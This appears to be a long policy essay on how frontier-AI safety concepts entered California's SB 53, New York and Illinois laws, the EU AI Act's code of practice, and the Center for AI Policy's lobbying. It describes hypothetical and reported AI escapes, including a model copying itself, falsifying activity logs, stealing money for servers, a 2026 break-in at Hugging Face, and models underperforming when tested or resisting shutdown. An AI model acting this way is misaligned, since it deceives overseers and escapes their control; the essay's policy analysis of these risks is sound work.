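| What has happened | SB 1047 | SB 53, July 2025 draft | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model used a permission that engineers had left open; nobody is hurt | Report within 72 hours if the escape demonstrably raises the risk of a critical harm | Report within 15 days | No incident report |
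| It also falsified its activity logs to hide the copying | As above | As above | Report within 15 days if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Having left by the open permission, without deceiving anyone, the copy steals $2 million to pay for servers | As above | As above | No incident report |
| The copy disrupts a hospital's computers and a patient is injured | As above | As above | Report within 15 days |

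SB 1047 used the phrase "escape of the model weights", and the July draft of SB 53 covered the unauthorised removal of weights whether or not anyone was hurt. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a forum post that called the law "a pretty great step", the final amendments limited this to cases where someone is killed or injured.

If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Read literally, this rule doesn't apply at the first stage, because nobody has been hurt and the model hasn't deceived anyone, so the escape isn't yet a critical safety incident. A sensible company would call the police anyway, but the law wouldn't require it to.

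If the company also assesses the danger from the escaped copy, a summary should reach the Office of Emergency Services with its next update, perhaps three months later. An employee might raise the alarm sooner, but the September amendments limited the law's protection to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. A programmer without those duties who noticed the copy would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law.

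Without the injury condition, a company might have had to report every employee who opened a file without permission, and a small state office could have missed the serious cases among hundreds of trivial ones. But the drafters could have excluded the trivial cases as SB 1047 did, by requiring a report only when an incident raised the risk of a critical harm. The committee's staff said the reporting system was meant to identify potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes", but if the danger is a model that can copy itself, a report that has to wait for an injury comes late.

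In 2026, an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's servers in an incident that closely resembled an unsupervised cyberattack. Only SB 53's rule on deception could have required a report, unless someone was injured or the damage exceeded $1 billion. Lawyers would then have had to argue about whether the model had deceived OpenAI itself, and whether a test of its hacking skills was "designed to elicit this behavior". Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymised annual summaries of the incidents it reviews.

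### What the definition leaves out

SB 53 doesn't cover the gradual loss of control that the British discussion paper described. People could voluntarily hand over decisions to AI one step at a time, without any model evading anyone and without any single incident marking the change. The law also doesn't cover a takeover in which machines end human self-government without killing or injuring many people or destroying much property, though that would also be an existential risk.

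SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes human extinction if it happens in a single incident, since that would kill more than 50 people. The bill puts extinction in the same category as a large industrial accident, and a company has the same duties whether it foresees 51 deaths or eight billion.

The committee's staff also described "systemic" risks, including lost jobs, the concentration of the industry in a few companies, and rulers who use AI to suppress dissent. None of these is a catastrophic risk under the law unless it leads to a qualifying incident. This exclusion was probably unavoidable in a bill about transparency for a few companies, because a developer can test whether its model helps people make a virus but has no comparable test for the model's effect on democracy.

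The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected that the bill would miss dangerous models from developers with less than $500 million in revenue, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. In 2024 the Chamber had argued that California should regulate high-risk uses of AI instead of the technology itself. Now the three groups wanted the bill to focus on "model risk" and on models "capable of catastrophic risk". Whether they meant it or wanted to make the bill harder to pass, they had started to argue in the bill's own terms. The legislature acknowledged in the bill's findings that smaller companies' models might become dangerous and need another law.

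SB 53 may also affect how companies talk about these dangers, because it forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. One commenter on the forum post worried that company representatives would say less about the subject in interviews and on their websites. Others replied that the law protects reasonable statements made in good faith, and that large developers have to publish summaries of their risk assessments anyway. These replies are persuasive for official documents, but less reassuring for an executive deciding whether to give a P(doom) on a podcast.

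### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the original version kept SB 1047's term "critical harm" and barred companies from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it. It also required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, while California requires only that the risk be foreseeable and material. The difference could matter for misalignment, because someone who puts the chance of disaster at 10 per cent clearly foresees it but wouldn't normally call it probable.

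The version of RAISE that takes effect on 1 January 2027 is closer to California's law. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that RAISE applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and requires them to publish safety frameworks. They will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, as under SB 1047, and can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation.

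Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, requires audits, which Wiener removed from California's SB 53. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), called SB 315 the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, two years before California's would have.

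## The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union passed a law on the most capable AI models before any American state did. Most of its AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, deals with particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, but one chapter deals with general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". European officials knew this term from banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators used it for the danger that one failing bank would bring down others and damage the wider economy, and in 2010 the EU set up a European Systemic Risk Board to watch for it. In 2022 the Digital Services Act extended the term to very large online platforms, whose owners must assess risks such as the spread of illegal content and harm to elections. Officials therefore already had supervisors, reports and legal duties for systemic risk, though few had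 any experience of regulating "x-risk".

### A definition built around the market

The Act's definition of systemic risk is a single long sentence. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, break it into three conditions:

- The risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole".
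- The impact can spread "at scale across the value chain", that is, through the companies that build products on a model and on to their customers.

The third condition is the closest to banking. If thousands of firms build on one model, a flaw in it can reach all of them, much as a bank's losses reach its creditors. It fits the forums' worry less well, because a model that escaped from its developer's computers before release could do harm without having any customers. The reference to the market reflects the Act's legal basis, which is mainly the EU's power to regulate the single market. The wording covers human extinction, but nobody on LessWrong would have described extinction as a significant impact on the EU market.

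High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. British officials had defined frontier AI in almost the same words, and both definitions have the same weakness, because the most advanced models keep changing. Legislators therefore added a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception. A model below the threshold can also qualify if its reach gives it a significant impact on the market, according to *Recital 111*, one of the Act's explanatory paragraphs, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

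### Control and alignment in recital 110

The articles of an EU law impose duties. The numbered recitals before them explain the law's purpose and help courts interpret it, but impose no duties. The AI Act's article defining systemic risk mentions neither control nor alignment. Legislators put both words in recital 110, which lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks needing attention (European Commission, *Recital 110*). They took the phrase from the Bletchley Declaration and attributed the concern to "international approaches", so a sceptical member of the European Parliament could accept the recital as a report of other people's worries.

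The passage also covers weapons and hacking. The longer extract in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 110 Systemic risks of general-purpose AI models* includes models that make copies of themselves. Earlier, the recital mentions harm to democratic processes and the spread of false or discriminatory content. People who feared either a rogue superintelligence or biased software could find their concern in the recital.

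In November 2023, near the end of the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general-purpose AI models and proposed that companies regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The Future of Life Institute, which had published the open letter calling for a pause, campaigned for binding rules. The final Act combines the two approaches. Developers of models with systemic risk have a legal duty to "assess and mitigate" it, but the details are in a voluntary code of practice. Companies that don't sign the code must show in another way that they meet the duty.

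The wording becomes more specialised as the texts become more detailed:

| Text | Authors | Legal effect | Wording for the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 3(65) | EU legislators | Defines a term used in binding duties | "Systemic risk", with negative effects on safety or society |
| Recital 110 | EU legislators | Guides interpretation | "Issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
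| Code of practice, Appendix 1 | Independent experts appointed by the Commission | Offers a voluntary way to meet the duties | "Misalignment", "self-replication", "power-seeking", "deception" |

### Loss of control in the code of practice

Nine experts led the drafting of the code's safety and security chapter, published on 10 July 2025. They included Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement, and Markus Anderljung, the lead author of the 2023 paper that proposed "frontier AI" as a category for regulators. In a statement reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the nine describe themselves as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking.

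The code's safety and security chapter specifies four systemic risks that every company signing it must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Loss of control means people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Unlike California's definition, this one sets no threshold of deaths or damage. It also doesn't require the loss to be permanent, whereas the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* does. Companies therefore have to consider even losses of control that they could quickly reverse.

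Samwald and colleagues then list what might cause the loss of control: misalignment, deception, self-replication, self-improvement, resistance to having its goals changed, and "power-seeking behaviour". This list is close to the forums' account of the danger. It also passes the test that the Bletchley Declaration failed, because companies would have little reason to assess this risk if researchers proved that people could always switch off a superintelligence. The definition therefore keeps the advocates' claim about control as well as their words, but it never mentions extinction. The closest the drafters came was to include "permanently irreversible" harm among the features that help make a risk systemic.

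A separate list covers a model's "propensities", or tendencies. The first two of its ten entries are misalignment with human intent and misalignment with human values. The example given for the second is "disregard for fundamental rights", which gives a human rights lawyer a reason to care about misalignment. The list also includes discriminatory bias, unreliable performance and the tendency to "hallucinate", or make things up.

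The drafters put "goal-pursuing", "power-seeking" and "colluding" in quotation marks, apparently because they were uneasy about these terms. They defined "deception" by its effects, as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, such as a model underperforming when it detects that someone is testing it. "Lawlessness" means acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties a person would have in the same position. Under these definitions, as under California's comparison with human crimes, a regulator doesn't have to decide whether a machine has intentions.

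A company that signs the chapter must write scenarios for each specified risk, test its model, estimate the risk and compare the result with "tiers" it set in advance. If the risk is too high, the company must add safeguards and start again. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises this as a process that companies must repeat until every identified risk is acceptable. The company decides what "acceptable" means, but must justify its criteria to the AI Office.

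The code of practice kept one habit from the forums, forecasting with probabilities. Companies must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far. They may give these estimates as "probability distributions" and draw on forecasts pooled with other developers. The forecasts cover dates and capabilities, so a company can comply fully without stating a P(doom).

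### How the drafts changed

Hundreds of people from industry, universities and civil society took part in drafting the code. An initial consultation drew 427 submissions. The European Commission published the first draft on 14 November 2024, and a survey on that draft drew another 354 submissions. The draft listed six systemic risks, including loss of control, automated AI research and large-scale illegal discrimination. It described loss of control in one line, as the inability to control powerful autonomous models.

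CDT Europe (2024), a digital rights group in Brussels, called the concept "fuzzily conceptualised" and said it lacked clear evidence of severe risk. Discrimination came last on the list, despite extensive research on bias in existing models. The group called this order "backwards" and warned that companies would read it as a ranking. It asked the drafters to put the least speculative risks first or to say that the order meant nothing. It also wanted them to add invasions of privacy, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

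Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024), a summary of the company's comments on the same draft, calls loss of control "a speculative notion without a clear definition or threat model". Hugging Face runs a platform where developers, many of them small or open-source projects, share AI models. It suspected that the drafters had chosen risk categories from the largest developers' safety policies because those developers would accept them more readily. Smaller firms would then have to spend money on remote dangers while more likely ones, such as failures of badly tested AI in public services, went unaddressed.

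The complaint about the definition was fair, and the final version is much more specific. The charge of speculation is weaker now, because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's own systems in July 2026. But one breach doesn't show that loss of control deserves more attention than discrimination, which was the main point in dispute.

The company's suspicion also has some support. In *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published on 19 December 2024, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues say they chose risks by looking for dangers already recognised in major international reports, including an interim version of the *International AI Safety Report*, and for dangers that some developers or scientists had shown they could assess. These criteria are sensible, but they favour risks that the largest laboratories and the summit process had already studied, which by late 2024 included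 loss of control.

The second draft changed the label to "Loss of human oversight", dropped the word "dangerous" from the headings for capabilities and propensities, and put "deceive" in quotation marks. The drafters explained that capabilities are not risks in themselves, but gave no reason for the new label. "Oversight" was more familiar in Brussels, because the Act requires human oversight of AI systems in high-risk uses. It was also a weaker word for what people on the forums feared, since a person can watch a model misbehave and still be unable to stop it.

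The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published on 11 March 2025, restored the old label, "Loss of control". It says stakeholders had found this label clearer but doesn't identify them, so it's impossible to tell whether safety groups, companies or civil servants asked for the change. The draft also removed the quotation marks around "deceive".

The same draft moved discrimination from the risks that companies must always assess to a list for "potential consideration". The drafters said they took such risks seriously but thought other parts of the Act and other laws, such as the EU's data protection rules, dealt with them better. Critics had already objected to a similar two-tier list in the second draft, because the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly includes harm to fundamental rights. About three months before discrimination was moved, CDT Europe had asked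 for harms backed by evidence to come first, and discrimination was the main one. In the final chapter, discrimination is one of many examples that companies must draw on when they look for further risks.

Commission staff at the AI Office raised a different problem in a note in the second draft. They argued that "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for every company, including those that never sign the code, so the list of risks might belong in the AI Office's official guidelines instead. They took no position on whether loss of control was plausible, and the list stayed in the code.

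People who disagreed about the list could still agree on remedies. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts in fields including AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes and discrimination. They rated 27 measures and thought many of them effective and feasible. The three that stood out were reporting incidents and sharing security information, having outsiders audit models before release, and assessing risks before release. Experts on bias and on misalignment can both support audits even if they want auditors to look for different things.

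### Whether annexes protect specialist vocabulary

The European case seems to support a belief among lobbyists that specialist terms last best in annexes, where few politicians look. "Power-seeking" and "self-replication" would have been hard to defend in a parliamentary debate, but no parliament voted on the appendix that contains them. Its main readers are safety staff at a few companies, who already know the terms and need them, because an engineer can design a test for self-replication but not for "negative effects on society as a whole".

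However, who wrote the appendix, and for whom, probably mattered more than its position. The Act also has annexes, but legislators wrote them, and they contain little of this language. Annex XI uses the word "alignment" for an engineering step that developers must document along with fine-tuning, rather than for an unsolved problem. The code's appendix reads differently because people like Bengio and Anderljung helped write it for specialists.

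Interest groups went through the code's appendix line by line, and its label for loss of control changed twice in four months. Changing recital 110 in that period would have required reopening the Act. The appendix also has less force than the Act, because it applies only to companies that sign the code, and the Act's definitions prevail wherever the two conflict. The third draft recommended reviewing the code every two years, so later experts could remove "power-seeking" from it much more easily than legislators could remove "systemic risk" from the Act.

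Advocates who want their terms to last would do better to get a short phrase into the law and the technical detail into the code. A phrase in recital 110 gave the code a legal basis for including loss of control, and the code cites the recital when it introduces the four specified risks.

### Signatories and enforcement in 2026

By 30 July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral AI had committed to signing the code and Meta had refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, a page by a participant in the drafting. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta still has to meet the Act's requirements for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025.

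The Commission had to wait another year before it could enforce the rules on AI models. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) described Brussels as the world's top AI regulator from 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models and ask for access to them, and companies that break the rules face fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover. But Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reported that the unit responsible had only 36 people. Unlike California, which relies on the courts to penalise developers, the Commission can impose fines itself and order a company to withdraw a model.

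By then, legislators had amended the Act through a package called the AI Omnibus. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, explains that the package postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without the subject's consent. CDT Europe had wanted the code's drafters to treat both kinds of content as systemic risks. The ban is stronger than a duty to assess those risks. The Commission began enforcing the rules on systemic risk on schedule.

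The Hugging Face breach happened less than two weeks before the new powers took effect. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company's blog post, and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The third draft of the code had proposed that companies report within five days if their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity incident or copied its own weights out of secure storage, whether or not anyone was hurt. In California, whether anyone was hurt would matter a great deal. On 31 July, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported that OpenAI had set out how its safety work followed the code.

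The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk. Mätzler had found the Office very cooperative before August, but the requests showed that it expected companies to have their documents ready. The Office also opened a channel for whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support the testing of models.

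Officials are still working out what parts of the code mean. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, is a legal analysis of the section on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. Companies must assign four responsibilities: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The analysis draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with a checklist. Regulators need to know which manager is responsible for a risk, a question that forum essays on misalignment seldom address.

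## The Center for AI Policy and the move from forum essays to memos and draft bills

Many of the congressional staffers who met Akash Wasil in 2023 asked him for draft legislation, and he had none to give them. The Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group in Washington, spent the next two years trying to supply such drafts. Four volunteers with no political experience launched the group in June 2023. Jason Green-Lowe, a lawyer who had worked on product safety cases, joined as legislative director and soon took charge. He had been a rationalist and an effective altruist for about 13 years by then, so he knew the forums well. He later hired three lobbyists who each had at least ten years' experience, hoping they would teach the AI specialists how Congress works and learn from them why AI might be dangerous.

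The Center for AI Policy registered as a 501(c)(4), a kind of non-profit that may lobby for particular laws and endorse candidates. Ordinary charities can do only a little lobbying and cannot endorse candidates, but their donors get a tax deduction.

### The model bill

The Center for AI Policy had met more than 50 congressional staffers while it was still drafting its bill, according to *Talking With People Who Speak to Congressional Staffers about AI risk*, a notice of an early interview with Green-Lowe and a colleague. The center's *Release* (2024) announced the bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, that April. The act would have created a federal agency to regulate frontier AI, with permits for advanced systems, monitoring of AI hardware, protection for whistleblowers and emergency powers.

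Many forum posts warn that companies may capture their regulators. To guard against this, the bill barred the agency's senior officials from owning AI stocks and from lobbying for three years after they left, and it excluded from those posts anyone who had worked at a frontier laboratory in the previous three years. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the bill clause by clause in *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, shared the worry about revolving doors but thought the rule might be too harsh, an objection he could make only because the bill specified a number of years.

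Like Wasil, the group had to work out which part of the government would house its proposed regulator, because staffers kept asking. The center's staff studied the organisation charts of three departments and talked to employees of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards but does not enforce them. NIST did not want to start enforcing them, which the group would not have learned from the academic literature. The group concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new office. That December, Senator Mitt Romney proposed the same arrangement in a bill.

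The bill had no sponsor in Congress when it came out, according to a Politico Pro report quoted in the LessWrong post *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). Green-Lowe didn't mention one when he listed the group's achievements a year later. By then he had rewritten the bill to appeal to Republicans by relying more on private auditors and less on civil servants. The new version, described in Center for AI Policy (2025), exempted any developer that spent less than $1 billion on training. Other developers would need an independent auditor to certify their safeguards. The government office would then review the audit and could demand more safeguards before issuing a permit.

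The Center for AI Policy did not expect many people to read its bill, so *Model Legislation* (2025) offers a two-page summary, a section-by-section explainer, a cost estimate and a policy brief with the reasoning. A legislative director can read the summary, while a committee's lawyer checks the explainer. A forum essay would have put all of this material in one document and left readers to find the part they needed.

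Both press releases use "catastrophic risks" and "public safety" instead of "extinction", "misaligned" and "superintelligence". On the EA Forum, Green-Lowe wrote that misaligned superintelligence would probably pursue "artificial goals that are terrible for all humans". The 2025 release kept part of this claim, warning that the largest models would soon "likely be smarter and more powerful than their human controllers", but it didn't explain why such a model might turn against those controllers. A staffer could have thought the danger was careless companies, a problem that an audit might well fix, but Green-Lowe also feared that a model would deceive its auditors.

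### Four hundred meetings

In under two years the group, which usually had about six full-time staff, held 406 meetings with congressional offices. Its lobbyists tried to meet most of the people responsible for AI policy in both chambers for half an hour every quarter. It also held panels on subjects such as AI and music to reach staffers who would never have accepted a meeting about catastrophe. In February 2025 it brought 14 university teams to Capitol Hill to demonstrate the risks of AI, and Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, spent half an hour viewing the exhibits.

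Green-Lowe reports that talk of banning or pausing work on superintelligence produced "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting", while talk of compulsory security audits led to invitations to come back, often to see someone more senior. He thought a global moratorium would probably do more to prevent a disaster if governments could enact and enforce one, but he saw no way to help bring that about. So the center asked for less than it believed the danger called for, and told its forum readers so. His account is useful evidence about 2023 to 2025, though he doesn't say how many offices heard the request for a ban or pause, or how his lobbyists worded it.

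The center also made smaller requests. Its *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024) acknowledged that an election year left little time for major laws, and proposed cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and whistleblower protection.

Three congressional offices accepted the center's edits to their bills, for instance to strengthen a safety office's powers. None of the three bills passed, which Green-Lowe blames on an unusually unproductive Congress. He won't name the offices because that would break Washington's conventions, so outsiders can't judge how much the edits mattered. The center also endorsed about a dozen bills. It was the only group listed as supporting the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have spent $5 million on ways for sellers of synthetic DNA to check who their customers are. Green-Lowe thought it "pretty insane" that no other group had endorsed it, because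 Congress takes a lack of outside support as a sign that experts don't care about a bill.

The meetings had less effect on what Congress itself wrote. Over the same period, it produced two long, nonbinding reports on AI. According to Green-Lowe, the words "existential" and "alignment" appear only in two footnotes, where the reports cite sources to dismiss existential risk as unsupported by rigorous evidence.

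The center reported spending $483,720 between December 2023 and early 2025, according to Legis1, a service that tracks lobbying. Meta spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024.

### How the money ran out

In 2024 several donors wrote the center six-figure cheques after a single half-hour call. In 2025 eight funders turned it down, including Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The group needed about $133,000 a month and had $150,000 left by May. Green-Lowe appealed to readers of the EA Forum for donations and encouraged his staff to look for other jobs.

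He says none of the funders gave him a specific criticism. Some preferred other projects, some had heard from third parties that the center was a poor investment, and some no longer thought politics was an effective way to make AI safer. A commenter who worked in government relations suspected that press coverage linking advocacy groups to their donors had made the donors nervous. Another wondered whether funders with stakes in AI companies were reluctant to fund anything that might slow those companies down, but admitted having no firm evidence.

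The center had also hired too quickly, put some people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Disagreements about its direction contributed to the departure of two founding members. When asked, in effect, whether the work had made a difference, one former employee said nobody really knew. That is a fair answer, because the center was mostly building relationships for a crisis in which Congress might suddenly want a plan, and it closed before such a crisis came.

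The Center for AI Policy's *AI Policy Weekly #77* lists what the staff finished in their last normal week, including a careful estimate that the model bill would cost the government roughly $60 million a year and the industry $1 billion.

### Three researchers for every advocate

The appeal for donations was the first of seven posts that Green-Lowe published under the name Mass_Driver. The series, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, argues that people worried about AI had spent far too much on research and far too little on telling politicians about it.

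He counted the full-time equivalent of 202.5 researchers and 55.75 advocates working on AI governance in the United States, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He went by job titles on organisations' websites and on LinkedIn, and left out technical researchers, government employees and his own staff of ten. The figures are less precise than they look, and they are hard to check because he did not publish the list. Some organisations on it prefer to be seen as mainstream think tanks that happen to cover AI, and he did not want a quarrel about that to distract from his argument.

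He thought their discretion was a mistake anyway. Politicians who believe that a group is an ordinary national security think tank have no particular reason to call it when something goes wrong with AI, and those who see through the presentation have no reason to trust the group. This practical argument for directness holds whether or not the word "extinction" puts people off.

His main argument is about how directly a piece of work changes what AI companies do. A legislator who passes a law changes their incentives directly. A lobbyist is one step away, the person who drafts the lobbyist's bill is two, a researcher who comments on the draft is three, and one who classifies types of policy without recommending any is four. Work at each step multiplies the effect of work one step closer, so he argues that many people should do the closer work and few the more distant work. In the same way,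 a building site with a thousand builders can use a full-time surveyor, but a site with only two people needs both of them to build.

Green-Lowe also estimated how much time a staffer could give each policy proposal. If a staffer works 3,000 hours a year and covers six policy areas, each with 20 topics, and each topic has 25 competing proposals, there is one hour a year for each proposal, and perhaps half of that is lost to interruptions. The numbers are illustrative, but believable given the job advertisements for legislative assistants. Reading a 73-page RAND paper on whether AI could cause extinction would take several times the time available. Green-Lowe complained that even a cabinet member who read all of it would find nothing to act on, because it mostly recommends more research.

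Many offices lacked basic information. In December 2024, at least five offices he met with, some of them with members on the Judiciary Committee, were very surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. Two months later he met a member of the House who didn't know that people can't simply read how a large language model reaches its answers. The director of a district office asked him for material explaining what a data centre is. Leticia García Martínez quotes these examples in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* and says British parliamentarians surprised her in the same way when she began briefing them for the campaign group ControlAI.

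### What researchers can reply

An advocate without a worked-out policy has little to offer a staffer who already agrees. Green-Lowe's account of the spring of 2023, when warnings about AI alarmed Congress, supports this. He believes advocates wasted that opportunity because they had neither a concrete policy nor a network to promote it. More lobbyists would have supplied the network but not the policy.

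Researchers can also argue that a policy may do harm. In 2021 Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, wrote that people in the field did not even agree on whether speeding up AI would be good or bad. By 2023 he tentatively favoured some policies. Green-Lowe thought that by 2025 there was no longer any excuse for being tentative. He compared the cost of audits with the value of even a small cut in the risk of a billion deaths, and found the audits easily worthwhile. But the comparison holds only if audits reduce the risk at all, which is the kind of thing researchers are supposed to find out.

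The fifth post lists eleven "orphaned" policies, ideas that researchers had proposed but nobody had turned into a usable document. One was a waiver that would let AI companies discuss safety standards without breaking competition law. Lawyers had suggested it in 2021, but by Green-Lowe's account nobody had written the letter for an official to sign. A commenter who was not a policy specialist found only three or four of the ideas clearly good, and thought that requiring developers to carry insurance, for example, might make them more careless. On this view, having many more proposals than drafts is healthy because most proposals deserve to be dropped. Green-Lowe replied that he didn't mind having five or ten times as many ideas as drafts, but objected to spending five or ten times as many hours on them with nobody responsible for choosing the best and writing them up.

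Green-Lowe also underestimated how much some papers influence policymakers. He cited Dan Hendrycks's 55-page overview of catastrophic AI risks, which has only about six pages of suggestions, as an example of research too remote to help. Yet Wasil's list of dangers for staffers came from that overview, and several researchers who wrote the paper that defined "frontier AI" were advising the British government within months. Civil servants in London and Brussels had specialists to read such papers, while most congressional offices had one assistant who also covered five other subjects, so Green-Lowe's argument is much stronger for Congress than for governments in general.

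García Martínez takes a sensible middle position on research and advocacy. She calls research a necessary first step and uses a lot of it in her meetings, but thinks that at some point the months spent on a fine detail would be better spent talking to lawmakers. She agrees that advocacy needs more money and people, but doesn't put much weight on the ratio.

### Advice on writing for an office

Green-Lowe wanted researchers who would never become lobbyists to write differently, mostly by using specific nouns and numbers. A staffer who reads "The government could require owners of advanced AI chips to register their location" still has to work out all the details. Green-Lowe would instead write that the Department of Energy should hire three full-time agents to collect and analyse annual reports on the location of two named chip models. Readers who think three agents are far too few can then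 suggest a different number.

He recommended a paper from the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, as a model. It proposes an early warning system for AI and specifies the budget, the number of staff, where in government they would work and the steps they would follow. It contains no legislative text and doesn't need any, because Congress has its own lawyers who can turn a detailed plan into a bill. For the same reason, he told researchers not to be afraid of drafting bills themselves. A useful bill may be only three pages long, and congressional offices forgive formatting mistakes.

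Many researchers work for charities and worry that taking a position counts as lobbying. Green-Lowe pointed out that American law lets charities publish research that argues for a view, provided they set out the facts fully enough for readers to form their own. He also suggested that anyone who had spent four weeks on a paper should spend eight more hours getting it to someone with the power to act on it.

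Some forum writing has moved in this direction. In 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, and opened an inbox for comments. The LessWrong post *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet* reports on a week spent reading the draft section by section with the help of an AI model. It is a long, traditional forum post, but it offers the kind of criticism the sponsors had asked for.

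### One claim in a forum post and in a leave-behind

Alon Torres's *Congressional Briefing Printouts*, a kit for people who visit congressional offices, shows how an advocate shortens an argument for a busy reader. It includes the *Meeting Cheat Sheet*, which is for the visitors' own use, and *AI Safety Briefing*, which they leave with the office, both from April 2026. Torres made them with material from ControlAI and PauseAI, two groups that want governments to stop the development of superintelligence. The briefing is four pages long, but its first page works as a one-page brief.

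Torres and Green-Lowe both make the claim that federal law does not require AI developers to guard against a disaster.

| Element | Green-Lowe, EA Forum, 2025 | *AI Safety Briefing*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | An objection: why not push for a ban or a pause? | A box headed "Bottom line" |
| Hedges | Audits would be "marginally helpful"; a moratorium would "probably" do more | Almost none |
| Evidence | An account of what Congress had and hadn't debated, with exceptions | A list of regulated products, including dog food, beside a list of unregulated AI dangers |
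| Authority | His own meetings with staffers | Heads of AI companies, Nobel laureates and opinion polls |
| Request | Compulsory audits, and donations to the center | A classified briefing, orders to two federal departments and an international treaty |

The heading "Bottom line" follows a convention of American military writing, which puts the conclusion first in case the reader stops there. Forum readers expect to work through the objections before reaching the conclusion. Torres's order suits an office much better. Dog food is also a good choice, because a staffer will remember it and can repeat it to the boss.

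The short version also makes a broader claim that is easier to dispute. Green-Lowe wrote that no federal law required developers to guard against *existential* risks, while Torres writes that there are "zero federal safety requirements for AI development". Torres adds that a restaurant owner has more legal obligations than an AI developer. He does not limit this comparison to federal law, although California's SB 53 had been in force since January. On the first page, he correctly attributes the estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance of catastrophe to Dario Amodei, but on the fourth he attributes it to "the CEOs building these systems". Green-Lowe's qualifications make his post slow to read, but they would have prevented most of these problems.

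The quotations from company heads are hard to dismiss, but they show only that important people are worried. Torres lists many incidents in which AI systems deceived people or resisted shutdown, but barely explains why training produces such behaviour. A staffer whose director asks why companies don't simply fix it would find little in the four pages to answer with.

The requests are on the last page, so anyone who reads only the first page learns that "the time for Congress to act is now" but not what to do. Any member can act on one of them by asking for a briefing, but no member can order the Defense Department to treat superintelligence as a threat. The center's model bill was less vivid, but it specified who would issue a permit and what a company had to do to get one. Wasil, whose own submission to a federal agency ran to more than 20 pages, had wanted something in between.

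### "AI 2027"

"AI 2027," the most conspicuous exception to all this advice, appeared in April 2025, a few weeks before the center ran out of money. It is a scenario of about 70 pages with long research supplements. One of its authors, Thomas Larsen, had co-founded the Center for AI Policy. Another, Scott Alexander, writes one of the best-known blogs in the rationalist community. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had forecast AI progress at OpenAI before he resigned in 2024.

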